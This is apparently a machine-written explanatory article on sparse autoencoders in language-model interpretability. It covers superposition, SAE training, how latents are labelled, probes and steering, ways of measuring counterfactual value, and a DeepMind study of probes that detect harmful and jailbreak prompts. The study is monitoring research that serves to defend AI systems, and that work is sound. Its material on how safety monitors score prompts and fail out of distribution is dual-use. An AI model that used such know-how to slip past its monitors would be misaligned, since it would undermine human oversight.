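# Have Sparse Autoencoders Been Useful? Practical Results and Counterfactual Value

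## What sparse autoencoders are and what was hoped of them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It is meant to break that activity into parts that people can recognise and name, such as "this text is in Arabic script" or "this passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge". From 2023 to early 2025, SAEs were the main focus of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain neural networks by breaking them into components. Researchers now dispute whether that effort was worthwhile. SAEs have yielded millions of candidate parts, many of them recognisable, but critics argue that simpler methods do most practical jobs at least as well.

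### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer. A neuron is one position in such a list. If every neuron stood for one concept, researchers could see what a model was processing by checking which neurons were active. Some neurons do, but in language models they seem to be rare. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. It also cites an older example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

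One explanation is the superposition hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) set out this hypothesis and tested it on very small networks. A feature here is a concept or property that the model itself represents. The hypothesis assumes that each feature has a direction in the space of activations, and that the activation vector extends further in that direction when the feature is more strongly present. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles to one another, but far more that are almost at right angles. A model that uses those extra directions can represent more features than it has neurons. Because the directions overlap slightly, an active feature makes others look slightly active too, which is called interference. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, overlapping features seldom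 occur together and interference stays low.

In their simplest experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When the features were rare enough, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 adds about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) to the value recovered for each neighbour. The network's last step subtracts a little from every value and sets anything negative to zero, which removes most of this noise. A linear network, which lacks that last step, never learned more than two features.

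Anthropic, the AI company where both groups did most of this work, first tried training models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues report that this failed because a model can predict better when a neuron responds to several features, even without superposition. Suppose a model has a single on/off neuron and four equally common features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that case perfectly but has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of about 0.7. The researchers therefore turned to decomposing a model's activations after training. The superposition hypothesis is still disputed as an account of large models, but it explains why SAEs are designed as they are.

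### How an SAE works

If the hypothesis is right, each activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions from a list with far more entries than the vector has dimensions. Recovering that list is called dictionary learning, and an SAE does it approximately, with two layers and a training rule.

Take an activation vector x from one place in the model. The encoder computes

h = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + c)

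Here b is a learned offset, W_e is a table of learned weights with one row for each entry in the dictionary, and c is a list of learned adjustments. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. The result h is a long list of strengths, most of them zero. Each entry in h is a latent. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

x̂ = W_d h + b

Each column of W_d is the direction that belongs to one latent, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to their strengths. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss

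‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the strengths in h, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher picks. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that without this sparsity term, the SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything meaningful. The researcher also has to fix or penalise the length of the directions. Otherwise, training could lower the sparsity term by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match, without changing anything else. The researcher doesn't tell the SAE which concepts to find.

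For example, suppose the activation vector is x = (1.2, 1.6, 1.0), the offset b is zero, and the dictionary has four latents for three dimensions. For simplicity, each latent's encoder weights equal its decoder direction.

| Latent | Direction | Encoder value before ReLU | Strength h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1.6 − 2.0 = −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 + 0 = 1.0 | 1.0 |
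| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.0 + 0 = 2.0 | 2.0 |

The decoder returns 1.0 × (0, 0, 1) + 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 1.0), an exact reconstruction from two active latents. If latent 3 tends to be active on questions and latent 4 on travel writing, a person could read the vector as "travel writing, and a question".

Latents 1, 2 and 3 could also have rebuilt x exactly, with strengths 1.2, 1.6 and 1.0, but these sum to 3.8, compared with 3.0 for the pair. With λ = 0.1 the loss would be 0.38 instead of 0.30, so training pushes towards the pair, which uses fewer latents. Training also pushes the pair's strengths slightly too low, because reducing them to 0.95 and 1.95 raises the error to 0.005 but lowers the penalty to 0.29, for a total loss of 0.295. Later variants avoid this side effect. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths for each input. JumpReLU SAEs give each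 latent a learned threshold, set strengths below it to zero and leave those above it unchanged.

Bricken and colleagues tried several more powerful dictionary learning algorithms but settled on the SAE, partly because it can handle very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover information from the activations that the model itself cannot use. An SAE's encoder is about as simple as one of the model's own layers, so the model can plausibly extract whatever the encoder can.

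### How latents get their names

Training produces numbered latents without labels, so someone has to work out what each one responds to. (Many papers call the latents themselves "features". The distinction matters because a given latent may or may not match anything the model represents.) The usual method is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which a latent is most active, and look for what they share. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) shows such passages for one latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and nearly all of them name the Golden Gate Bridge. Another method lists the words that a latent's direction makes more likely to come next. Shu and colleagues give an example in which the listed words are variants of "food" and "product", while the top passage is about how cooking modifies starch.

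Reading only the passages that activate a latent most strongly can mislead, because the latent may respond to other things at lower strengths. In a one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for which 81% of the activating tokens were in Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens. The share was 98% where the latent was strongly active and 25% where it was barely active. They therefore graded latents on passages from the whole range of strengths. A single annotator, one of the authors, scored 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for samples from latents and 0 for neurons. Anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and 0 meant that the annotator could not even form a guess. The gap is large, but it is based on one person's judgement.

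Nobody can interpret millions of latents by hand, so researchers have language models do it, following a method from Bills and colleagues. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, Claude reads passages marked with a latent's activity and writes a short explanation, which serves as the latent's label. Claude then sees only the explanation and some new passages, and predicts how active the latent will be on each token. The label is scored by how closely these predictions match the real values. By this measure too, latents scored well above neurons. In a related test, Claude had to judge from the explanation alone whether a latent would make a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Automatic labels are therefore informative, but each is a hypothesis about its latent, and some are poor.

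### Probes, steering and baselines

Much of the dispute over SAEs concerns how they compare with older, simpler tools. The most important of these is the linear probe, a classifier that detects one concept from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher labels examples with and without the concept and uses them to fit a weight for each number in the activation vector. The probe adds up the weighted numbers and classifies the concept as present if the total passes a threshold. Training a probe takes little computation, but the researcher must know in advance what to look for and have labelled examples of it.

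*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) also illustrates a subtler objection to probes. An image model may contain a detector for dog heads in one layer, but only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in the layer before it. A probe on the earlier layer will still find a "dog detector", because those features together predict a dog's head very well. The probe's success therefore shows that the information is there, but not that the model has a dog feature at that point. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to understand the model, but it hardly matters to someone who only wants to sort pictures of dogs from other pictures. Much of the later argument depends on which of these goals one has in mind.

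Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or removing one while it runs. The researcher replaces x with x + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. The direction can come from an SAE. Bricken and colleagues gave their model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the Arabic latent at its maximum, and the model produced Arabic script instead of continuing to count. But v can also come from a much simpler method, such as averaging the activations on polite text and subtracting the average on rude text. Steering a model with an SAE is therefore weak evidence that steering requires one.

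A baseline is the best alternative to the method under test, given comparable data, effort and access to the model. For an SAE latent that detects harmful requests, a natural baseline is a linear probe trained on the same labelled examples. For an SAE direction that makes a model more polite, it might be an averaged direction like the one above, or an instruction in the prompt to be polite. The early SAE papers mostly compared latents with neurons. That comparison can test whether latents are easier to interpret, but it is a poor baseline for practical tasks such as filtering harmful requests, because few people would have used single neurons for them.

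### What researchers hoped to gain

People supported SAE research for at least three reasons, which are easy to confuse because the same trained dictionary is supposed to serve them all.

The most ambitious hope, later called enumerative safety, was for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts. Developers would like to be able to say that a model will never deliberately deceive its users, but testing cannot establish this because no test covers every input. Elhage and colleagues argued that a full list of features would help, because it would allow claims about everything the model can represent. They had in mind claims such as "no deception feature takes part in these particular computations". They did not expect a safe model to have no deception feature, because any model that understands the world has to represent lying. Olah described the idea as vague and highly speculative,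 and said that it would require solving both superposition and the problem of scale. A claim about all features also fails if the dictionary is missing some features or some latents are mislabeled.

A more modest hope was that sparse autoencoders would provide precise detectors and controls for chosen concepts. Bricken and colleagues say a good decomposition could be used to monitor a network for a specific feature and to change its behaviour in predictable ways. This requires a latent that is active when the concept is present and inactive otherwise, but not a complete dictionary. Even the latents they showcased met this requirement only partly. The Arabic latent failed to fire on some instances of the prefix "al-", the equivalent of "the", where a different latent fired instead. Probes and simple steering compete directly with sparse autoencoders for detection and control, because the user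 already knows which concept to target.

The remaining hope was to discover things nobody had thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders have an advantage here because they are trained without labels, whereas a probe can only detect a concept that someone has already chosen. Bricken and colleagues found a small example in base64, a scheme that encodes data as strings of letters and digits. Besides a general base64 latent, they found one that fired only on single digits inside such strings, and they traced it to a quirk in how the model's text is split into tokens. It is hard to imagine anyone training a probe for that. Errors that would ruin an inventory also matter less for discovery, because a latent with an approximate label can still suggest a hypothesis for a researcher to check by other means.

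A poor result for one of these hopes may be only weak evidence about the others. For example, an SAE that misses half of a model's concepts has failed as an inventory, but the half it finds might still include something surprising.

### From a one-layer model to Golden Gate Claude

In work that Anthropic published in October 2023, Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with one layer of 512 neurons, about the smallest that posed the problem. They trained SAEs of many sizes on 8 billion activation vectors and concentrated on one with 4,096 latents. Replacing the layer's activations with that SAE's reconstructions preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to how well the model predicted text. Other researchers, including Cunningham and colleagues, independently reached similar results around the same time. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34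 million latents on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, which at least partly answered the worry that the method would not work on large models. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. However, about 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Some latents responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, and others responded to deception, flattery or security flaws in code. The researchers warned against reading much into the second group, since a model can represent lying without being inclined to lie. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version steered in this way, called Golden Gate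 Claude, which became the best-known demonstration of the technique. Later that year other groups trained SAEs on GPT-4, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and SAEs dominated the field until prominent teams began to turn away from them in 2025.

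## How to measure what a method or an agenda adds

The counterfactual contribution of a method is the value of what happened minus the value of what would have happened without it. For example, an SAE produced Golden Gate Claude's behaviour, but if an averaged direction or a prompt would have worked as well, the SAE's counterfactual contribution to that result was small.

Any estimate of what a method adds depends on a guess about what people would have done without it. For a single tool and a single task, researchers can often replace the guess with an experiment that compares results from the tool with results from the best alternative. The guess is much harder to make for a research agenda, meaning a sustained programme of work by many people around one method or aim, because nobody can rerun two years of a field's history without it.

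### An invented audit

Suppose a team is looking for a hidden flaw in a model before its release. All the numbers here are invented.

| Tools the team uses | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Best baseline | 0.55 |
| SAEs | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.65 |

SAEs add 0.40 if the team would otherwise have had no tools, 0.05 if they replace the baseline, and 0.10 if the team uses them alongside the baseline. A researcher who reports only the rise from 0.20 to 0.60 is correct but leaves out the 0.10, which is the figure a team already using the baseline needs.

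A method can perform worse than the baseline and still be useful. If SAEs alone found the flaw with probability 0.50, and the other numbers stayed the same, they would be 0.05 worse than the baseline, but adding them to the baseline would still raise the probability of finding the flaw by 0.10, because the two methods would miss different flaws. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who tested SAEs at Google DeepMind in 2025, took a similar view. They hoped for an SAE that beat the baseline, but said one that came close while working in a clearly different way would also have been a good sign.

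Costs can change the answer again. Suppose finding the flaw is worth $1 million, SAEs cost $150,000 to train and use, and the baseline costs $10,000. Compared with having no tools, the baseline alone yields a net gain of $340,000, SAEs alone $250,000, and both together $290,000. The team should use only the baseline, even though SAEs find the flaw more often. But if someone has already released a free SAE for this model that costs almost nothing to use, the team should use both, for a net gain of about $440,000.

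The answer also depends on whether the question is about the past or the future. If the baseline did not exist when the team did its audit, SAEs contributed 0.40 at the time, even if someone invents an easier alternative a year later. But that alternative reduces what SAEs will add to the next audit.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

If the team uses both tools, its chance of success rises by 0.45. Without SAEs the chance would fall by 0.10, and without the baseline it would fall by 0.05. If each tool is credited only with the drop its removal would cause, the credits add up to 0.15. The remaining 0.30 is credited to neither tool because either one could have supplied it.

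Nuño Sempere's *Shapley values* (2019) gives a starker example. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at roughly the same time. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. Individual counterfactual impacts can also add up to more than the good actually produced. Sempere imagines that Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, while projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If both people fund P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15 units, because P needs both donations. If one funds Q and the other funds R, each has a counterfactual impact of only 10. Donors who want to maximise their own counterfactual impact will therefore choose P, which produces 15 units of good instead of the 20 they could have produced by funding Q and R.

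The Shapley value, a measure from cooperative game theory, avoids both problems. It is the amount a contributor adds when it joins those already present, averaged over every possible order of joining. In the audit, SAEs add 0.40 if they come first and 0.10 if they come second, so their Shapley value is 0.25. The baseline adds 0.35 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes second, so its value is 0.20. The two values sum to the joint improvement of 0.45. By the same method, Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus. Alice and Bob get 7.5 units each for funding P and 10 each for funding Q and R, so they now have a reason to pick the better option.

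Sempere argues that the Shapley value is the only measure that meets a few reasonable requirements. The shares must add up to the total, equivalent contributors must get equal shares, and someone who never makes a difference must get nothing. The order in which people contribute also must not affect their shares. Otherwise, a donor could wait until everyone else had committed and then claim the whole result. (Mathematicians usually state this last requirement differently, as a rule that a contributor's share in two projects combined must equal the sum of the shares in each.) With only one contributor, the Shapley value is the same as the ordinary counterfactual value.

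Critics object that the measure can give bad advice when other people's decisions are already final. Some of them draw on *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, in which the philosopher Derek Parfit rejects the idea that each person's impact is a share of the total. Suppose Bob has already given his $1,000 to P. Alice can complete P and produce 15 units, or fund Q and produce 10. Her Shapley value for completing P is still 7.5, so a simple application of the rule would have her fund Q and produce 5 fewer units. The audit has the same problem. A team that already uses the baseline would gain $100,000 by adding SAEs, at a cost of $150,000, but the SAEs' Shapley value of $250,000 makes them look well worth the cost.

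Defenders of the Shapley value reply that the calculation should include only people whose decisions are still open. Once Bob has paid, his payment is part of Alice's circumstances and she is the only contributor left, so her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact. That seems right, but it implies that the ordinary counterfactual is the better guide for someone who moves last. Large funders and laboratories seldom move last, since others adjust their plans in response.

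The other difficulty is deciding what counts as one contributor. In one of Sempere's examples, a government vaccinates 3 million people and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. The charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary. The same problem arises in the audit if the team counts two near-identical versions of the baseline as separate tools. SAEs then come first in only a third of the possible orders, and their Shapley value drops from 0.25 to (0.40 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3 = 0.20, although nothing about the audit has changed. Shapley values are therefore reasonable for dividing credit among contributors that everyone agrees on, but a poor way to decide whether to train an SAE.

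### From methods to research agendas

People, money and ideas can contribute to an agenda, as well as tools. Their impact is hard to measure because some contributors are replaceable. Cunningham and colleagues reached results similar to those of Bricken and colleagues at around the same time, so without one of the groups, SAEs would probably have appeared only slightly later. Each group may therefore have had a small counterfactual impact on the invention of the method, even if the method itself had a large one. This means that adding up the impacts of separate groups will not give the impact of the agenda.

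People who disagree about whether an agenda was worthwhile may also be judging different amounts of work. Suppose three teams work independently on a problem whose solution is worth $8 million, and each team costs $2 million and has an even chance of solving it. The first team adds $4 million in expected value. The second adds $2 million, because half the time the first team would have succeeded anyway, and the third adds $1 million. Together they add $7 million for $6 million, so the programme as a whole pays for itself, but the third team adds only $1 million for its $2 million. Someone who says the agenda was worth funding and someone who says it got too much funding could therefore both be right, because the first is judging the work's average value and the second its marginal value. Marginal value doesn't always fall, though, because a new method may need years of investment in software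 and trained staff before it produces anything useful.

We also need to subtract opportunity cost, the value of what people would have done with the same time and money. Sempere gives an example from charity. One funder puts $1 million into bednets, which persuades a second funder to add $400,000 that would otherwise have gone to something half as valuable. The first funder's counterfactual impact is $1 million plus $400,000 minus $200,000, or $1.2 million. A promising research agenda likewise attracts researchers from other projects, and it should get credit only for the difference between what they achieve on it and what they would have achieved elsewhere. That difference is negative if they would have achieved more elsewhere, even if their work on the agenda is good.

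### Discoveries that only come sooner

Many discoveries would have happened eventually, so the practical question is often how much sooner they happened. In *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries*, John Wentworth (2024) asked readers of the forum LessWrong for discoveries that nobody else was close to making. He reasoned that if someone else would soon have found the same thing, the discoverer probably had little counterfactual impact. He tentatively proposed Claude Shannon's information theory, Einstein's special relativity, penicillin, and Louis Pasteur's work on the germ theory of disease. He thought some of the ingredients for each had been around for decades without anyone putting them together.

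The replies show how hard such claims are to establish. One reader quoted Einstein as saying that special relativity was "ripe for discovery in 1905". The reader suggested general relativity as a better candidate, because its mathematics was much more obscure and the only people who came close were following Einstein's work. Another reader offered the structure of DNA as a discovery that others would soon have made, since James Watson and Francis Crick believed their rivals were months or perhaps a year behind.

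Being far ahead of everyone else does not guarantee an impact either. As a reply to Wentworth pointed out, a discovery is easiest to verify as ahead of its time if people neglected it for a long while, as they did Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance. But other scientists rediscovered those laws decades later, so Mendel's priority may have made little difference to biology. The same reply suggested that better evidence would be every expert in a small field saying they had been nowhere near the result, or a large new institute starting to produce major advances in a subject that had languished for lack of money. Even then, the experts might say so only out of graciousness, and the institute's founder might have known that the subject was about to advance anyway.

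Research tools add a further complication. Biologists found green fluorescent protein while studying how jellyfish produce light, and the person who gave this example in a reply knew of no one else who was close to finding it. Later, when cell biologists wanted a way to make proteins visible under a microscope, several laboratories tried it at once. The discovery may have been lucky, but once the protein was available, its best-known use was close to inevitable. The value of the discovery therefore depends on how good the next-best marker would have been.

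Speed can still be worth a lot. Suppose that important discoveries come once a year, each depends on the one before, and each is worth $1 billion a year from then on. Someone who makes next year's discovery this year brings every later one forward by a year. The world is then always one discovery ahead of where it would have been, which is worth $1 billion a year for as long as the pattern lasts. Most findings don't have a series of later discoveries depending on them. Suppose an SAE reveals something that saves $2 million a year, and other tools would have revealed it six months later. If nothing else depended on it, the SAE contributed $1 million.

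### Why one success or failure can mislead

Researchers try many tasks and mostly publish the ones that work. Suppose a method has no real advantage, but chance gives it an apparent win on 5% of tasks. A field that tries 20 independent tasks has a 64% chance of seeing at least one such win (1 − 0.95²⁰). A reader who sees only the published win cannot tell it from a real one. The risk is greater if researchers choose a task after looking through the latents, to suit what they found. Critics call this searching under the streetlight, meaning that researchers look where results are easy to find.

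Weak baselines also produce false wins. An SAE that outperforms a prompt written in five minutes may do worse than a prompt developed over an afternoon, and people who spent months on the SAE have little incentive to improve the prompt. A fair test needs a good task as well as a strong baseline. Smith and colleagues chose the detection of harmful requests. They wanted a downstream task, meaning one that a person can describe without mentioning interpretability. Success had to be objectively measurable and matter to other people, and the task had to be one where SAEs might plausibly have an edge.

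A failure on such a task is usually weak evidence, because even a useful method will fail at most things. As an invented example, suppose an SAE would fail a given test with probability 0.7 if SAEs are broadly useful and 0.9 if they are not. One failure is then about 1.3 times as likely if SAEs are not broadly useful, and should lower 50% confidence that they are to about 44%. Five independent failures are about 3.5 times as likely, and should lower it from 50% to about 22%.

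On these numbers, a success is three times as likely if SAEs are useful as if they are not (0.3 against 0.1). A single real success would therefore slightly outweigh four failures, so it matters a lot whether a reported success is real. If weak baselines mean that even a useless method would "succeed" a quarter of the time, the ratio is only 0.3 to 0.25, and a success is only weak evidence that SAEs are useful.

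Smith and colleagues reasoned similarly. They said that no single negative result was strong evidence against SAEs, since it was not yet clear which tasks suit SAEs best. But they thought that if SAEs were a big step forward, researchers should not have had such trouble finding compelling cases where SAEs beat baselines. Their own disappointing result alone would not have changed their plans, but several other groups had reported failures on different tasks.

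Real tests are not independent, however. Different groups often use the same publicly released SAEs, models and training recipe, and they may choose similar tasks. If five tests all fail because of one badly trained SAE, they amount to little more than one test, and the ratio stays close to 1.3. Five failures at detecting known concepts are also weak evidence about whether SAEs can find unknown ones. The 3.5 is thus an upper limit for failures of this strength, and the right figure depends on how much the tests had in common.

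### Casper's ten predictions

Writing down beforehand what would count as progress can help guard against selective reporting. On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, a researcher who had long argued that interpretability researchers should show that their methods help with practical tasks, published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper. The paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, came out on 21 May, and Casper assessed it the same day in *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024). His predictions follow, with the rival method he thought SAEs would have to beat.

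| Prediction | Probability | Rival to beat | Casper's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People inspect the inputs that activate latents and judge whether they make sense | 99% | None | Met |
| 2. Researchers change the model's behaviour with latents they picked for the purpose | 95% | None | Met |
| 3. A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | None | Met |
| 4. Fine-tuning the model through a small number of weights attached to latents | 20% | LoRA, a standard way to fine-tune cheaply | Not met |
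| 5. Running the model through its SAE removes abilities that the SAE's training data did not cover | 20% | A non-sparse autoencoder, and distillation (training one model to copy another) | Not met |
| 6. Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that appears in the SAE's training data | 25% | Screening the data | Not met |
| 7. Finding and fixing a new fault that does not appear in that data | 5% | None named | Not met |
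| 8. Spotting anomalies without examples, from how badly the SAE reconstructs them | 15% | A non-sparse autoencoder | Not met |
| 9. Training the model to withstand disturbances to its latents | 10% | None named | Not met |
| 10. Making arbitrary edits to the model, not ones chosen to suit the latents | 5% | Other editing and fine-tuning methods | Not met |

The paper gained 1 − p points for each thing it did and lost p points for each thing it did not do, where p was the probability Casper had given that the paper would do it. It gained 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20 points for the three things it did and lost 1.00 in total for the seven it did not, for a score of −0.74. The score also equals the number of accomplishments Casper saw, 3, minus the number he expected, 3.74.

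Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations, but the score is weak evidence of that. If the predictions were independent, his own probabilities implied a 33% chance that the paper would do none of the last seven things. The score also depends on what a team decides to put in one paper. Which predictions came true is more informative than how many did. Only the first three came true, and Casper had said in advance that those three would not show that SAEs could compete with other techniques. He praised the paper's "brilliant experiments and interesting insights" and called such demonstrations useful for science. But he saw no evidence yet that SAEs would help engineers more than their existing tools, and he began to wonder whether "safety washing" explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did.

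Zack M. Davis questioned Casper's criticism, asking whether the paper's steering experiments already counted as a practical task. Casper answered that the researchers had chosen edits to suit their latents instead of starting from a fixed list, and had not compared the results with any other editing method. He admitted that a good comparison would be difficult, because an SAE requires a lot of computation before the first edit. Chris Leong argued that independent researchers could run some of the missing experiments but could not test whether SAEs work on a model as large as Claude 3 Sonnet, so it made sense for Anthropic to do that first. This is a good defence of the paper, but it leaves open whether SAEs are useful. Aaron Scher sided with Casper and suggested an easy test that the paper lacked, which was to turn down the latents for sycophancy and see whether the model scores better on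 a sycophancy benchmark.

They also argued about side effects, which should count when measuring what an agenda adds. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told policymakers that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem of AI models. Casper thought the way Anthropic presented its results had helped create this impression. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that Anthropic had never claimed this and that Andreessen Horowitz was at fault. Casper called this basically fair but still thought headlines such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" contributed to the misconception. Ryan Greenblatt found the work useful but worried about the excitement around it, since it seemed bad to overrate a field that aims to catch subtle and dangerous failures.

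A year later, the Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* resolved to "no". A "yes" required researchers to achieve at least five of the remaining seven by 26 May 2025, on a model about as capable as Claude 3 Sonnet. The person who ran the market presumed that this had not happened and invited objections before closing it. The bar was high, and researchers could have achieved four of the seven without changing the result.

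### What a strong baseline counts against

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in 2025 that when a baseline beats an SAE, the implications depend on the kind of baseline. If it is another interpretability method, the result counts against SAEs but in favour of interpretability, because understanding the model's internals still helped. If it has nothing to do with interpretability, the result suggests that the task never needed interpretability, which counts against the whole field. Marks put most linear probes in the second group. Although a probe reads a model's activations, using it only to sort inputs, without examining the direction it has learned, does not involve interpreting the model.

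In the invented audit, suppose the baseline is another interpretability method. Interpretability as a whole then raises the chance of finding the flaw from 0.20 to 0.65, and SAEs account for only the last 0.10. If the baseline is instead a search of the model's training data, the team would have reached 0.55 without any interpretability, and the field adds only 0.10. SAEs add the same amount in both cases, but a funder deciding whether to support interpretability should draw very different conclusions.

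Marks contrasted both cases with flaws specific to SAEs, such as poor reconstructions and latents with no clear meaning. He doubted that losing to a probe reveals such flaws, since even a perfect SAE might not make a better classifier. Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind work, partly disagreed. He argued that if the case for SAEs is that they are useful, then losing at a useful task does count against them, and losing by a wide margin suggests that they failed to find the right concept. Both arguments can hold for the same result, because the task may not have needed interpretability and the SAE may also have been worse than it should have been.

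### Questions to ask of a claimed success

- Could someone who has never heard of latents tell whether the method succeeded?
- What would people have used instead, and did anyone try as hard to make that work?
- Do the numbers compare SAEs with nothing, with the best alternative, or with the alternative plus SAEs?
- Did the researchers choose the task before they looked at the latents, and how many other tasks did they try?
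- Does the comparison include the cost of training the SAE, or did someone else already pay it?
- Is the alternative itself an interpretability method?
- If the success is a discovery, has anyone confirmed it by other means, and how much later would it have come without SAEs?

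## Detecting harmful requests and other known concepts

Anyone who can label examples of a concept can train a linear probe to detect it, which takes little compute and doesn't require an SAE. Detection is one of the easiest uses of SAEs to test because researchers can score SAEs and probes on the same data. In most published comparisons, probes trained directly on a model's activations did better. The main exceptions come from Anthropic and from Goodfire, a company that applies interpretability to commercial AI systems.

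### Harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues published a test of whether a probe could detect harmful requests from users. Some of the requests included a jailbreak, which is text designed to make a model answer what it would normally refuse. A prompt counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked.

The researchers did not expect SAEs to do better on familiar data, since an SAE learns its latents without labels while a probe fits the labels directly. They hoped for an advantage out of distribution (OOD), on prompts that differ systematically from the training data. A dense probe uses every number in the activation vector, so it has thousands of weights and can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as punctuation. A sparse probe uses only a few latents. If harmful intent is a simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and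 the SAE has a latent for each, a sparse probe should use those latents and ignore the accidental differences.

The team took harmful training requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They added jailbreaks, mostly role-play ones, to some of the harmful prompts. They also made some harmless prompts that look harmful, such as ones asking how many words a harmful request contains. The OOD prompts came from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that did not appear in training. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 OOD examples. The activations came from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with about 9 billion parameters.

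The team scored each probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random harmful prompt than to a random harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. If three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, only one of the six pairs is in the wrong order (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a prompt, which makes it convenient for comparing methods, but it is a poor guide to how many false alarms a monitor will raise. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will raise about 50 false alarms for every harmful request it catches.

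The dense linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 out of distribution. Single latents generally did much worse and could not fit the training data, though the best one came close to the dense probe in some settings. Probes that combined about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on new prompts from the same sources, but their scores dropped out of distribution. The remaining gap to the dense probe was fairly small, and five latents were enough to close most of it. The researchers were surprised that the dense probe transferred better, because they had expected the opposite.

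They then checked whether their particular SAEs were the problem. Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, had been trained on general text that included no conversations written by the model. The team trained new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuned the existing ones on the same data. The two approaches worked about equally well, and fine-tuning closed roughly half the gap to the dense probe. Adding the harmful-intent prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

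In another experiment, they trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation vector instead of the vector itself. With the original Gemma Scope SAE, this lowered the score by about 0.002 on new prompts from familiar sources and by 0.048 on the OOD set. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat reduced the OOD drop only to 0.039. These probes could use the whole reconstruction, so the drop cannot come from limiting them to a few latents. The SAE must have discarded some information that mattered for unfamiliar prompts.

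The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs because the team had used latents to find and remove flaws in the training data, which also helped the dense probe. The task was also too easy for an SAE to show an advantage, since the dense probe already scored 0.999. The result still contributed to DeepMind's decision to deprioritize SAE research, but it left open whether SAEs would help where dense probes struggle.

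### Scarce data, wrong labels and unfamiliar prompts

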